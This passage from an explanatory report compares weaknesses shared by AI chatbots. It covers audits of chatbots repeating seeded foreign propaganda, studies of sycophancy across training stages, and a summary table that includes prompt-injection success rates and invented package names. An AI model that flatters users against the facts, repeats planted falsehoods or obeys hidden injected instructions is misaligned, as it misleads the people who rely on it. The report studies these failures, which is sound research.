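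The apparent doubling is partly due to chatbots refusing less often. They declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 and none in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. If the 18% refers to all questions, the chatbots repeated a falsehood in 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 (18/69), compared with 35% in 2025. Chatbots also gained access to the web between the two audits, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Web access made them more useful for some questions but could also expose them to false pages.

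Chatbots did better in a more recent test. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that they debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The test was small and only in English. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an audit in seven languages, found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, though it counted refusals to answer as failures.

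Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, tested some of the same chatbots as NPR with similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates. Google disputes NPR's method. It says that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the supposed failures included useful context and links.

These audits test a whole product, including its search tool, so a failure doesn't show what the model learned in training. One of NPR's questions was about a Ukrainian monastery that Russia shelled in June 2026, an attack Russia then blamed on Ukraine. A chatbot in use in mid-July could hardly have learned about this in pretraining. All six chatbots rejected Russia's false claim, so they probably relied on what they found online.

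The accuracy of chatbots' answers seems to depend heavily on the quality of the available pages. NPR cites a working paper by Wack which found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In NPR's test, sites aligned with a government appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. If a search returns the same false page to two chatbots, both can repeat it even if their models share no training data. Choosing sources better could help with this, while retraining one model on other text might not.

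Training data also plays a part. Wack and other researchers found that models may do much better on such questions when fact-checking articles enter their training data. In a *Nature* study described by NPR, models answered more positively about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers linked this to the government's control of the media, and found the same pattern in other countries with little press freedom. The experiments with planted documents suggest how this could happen, since even a small amount of slanted text can change what a model favors.

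Some failures would be hard for any system to avoid. If every page about a new event repeats the same false story, a careful person could be misled too. NPR counted a search engine as failing only if all the relevant results on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this standard, search engines failed more often than chatbots.

Every chatbot in the August 2025 audit repeated some false claims. According to The Decoder, Claude repeated them 10% of the time and Gemini 17%, while Perplexity, which had debunked every claim in 2024, repeated almost half. These rates don't show whether different chatbots repeated the same claims.

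### Agreeing with users too readily

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and support their views, even when those views are wrong. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money. Each model received two messages about each decision, from users leaning in opposite directions. An impartial adviser would give both users the same arguments. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

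Other tests find large differences between models. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) reports sycophancy rates of 40% for Mistral's models, 35% for Alibaba's Qwen, 12% for OpenAI's GPT and 11% for Google's Gemini. Google's open-weight Gemma models had a rate of 30%, so two model families from one company can differ greatly. Among the 12 models that also had LMArena scores, the more capable ones were less sycophantic. This is evidence against the idea that greater ability inevitably leads to sycophancy.

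*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, in long conversations. All eight became less sycophantic when the developer's instructions told them to put accuracy first, but seven also became more likely to withhold support that the user's situation warranted. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, so training can reduce it too.

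The usual explanation for sycophancy is training on human approval. If people prefer responses that agree with them, training on their preferences teaches the assistant to agree. In earlier work, Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic response. Labs that use this method could produce the same weakness without sharing data.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked when sycophancy appears in training. They used three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Another measured how often it agreed with a user's opinion, where 50% would be neutral. A third measured excessive support in personal advice. The table shows the three models' average scores.

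| Test | After pretraining | After training on example responses | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Excessive support in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models were trained on preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Base models were already sycophantic on two of the tests, perhaps because people replying to someone on the web often share that person's view. Excessive support in personal advice increased most when the models were trained on example responses.

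These results weaken the usual explanation but don't rule it out. Frontier models wrote many of the example responses, and those models had already been trained on human preferences. That training could have made them sycophantic, and the open models could have learned this from those responses. Yang and colleagues could not test this because the frontier models' training methods are secret. They also found that the preferred responses in all three models' preference data were somewhat more sycophantic than the rejected ones, according to a measure based on the models' internal activity, even though training on that data had little consistent effect on the scores.

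The style a lab aims for may also matter. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reporting that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. But users don't always prefer more flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found a chatbot deliberately made more sycophantic slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary version.

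All 102 models in that study showed some sycophancy. The evidence suggests that it has several shared sources, including web text, example responses written by other models, and training that rewards answers people like. Results from these small open models can't establish how much each source contributes in a frontier model.

### How the four compare

Only the studies of prompt injection and invented packages directly tested whether models from different labs make the same mistakes. The evidence on falsehoods and sycophancy shows that many models have the same kind of weakness, but not how often they fail on the same question.

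| Weakness | Recent measurement | Overlap between labs' models | Best-supported source | Closest to an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying hidden instructions | 2% to 44% success within 15 attempts | Many attacks work on several models | Instructions and data in one stream; post-training affects the rate | Claude Opus 5 |
| Inventing packages | 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions | All five models invented 104 of 2,282 names | Shared web text or convergence on naming patterns | Agents that check a registry |
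| Repeating seeded falsehoods | About a quarter of answers failed to debunk the claim | Unknown | Pages found by live search, with some effect from training text | Claude, at 10% in August 2025 |
| Sycophancy | 11% to 40% by model family | All 102 models favored the user's side on average | Web text and example responses; the role of human approval is disputed | GPT and Gemini models, at 11% to 12% |
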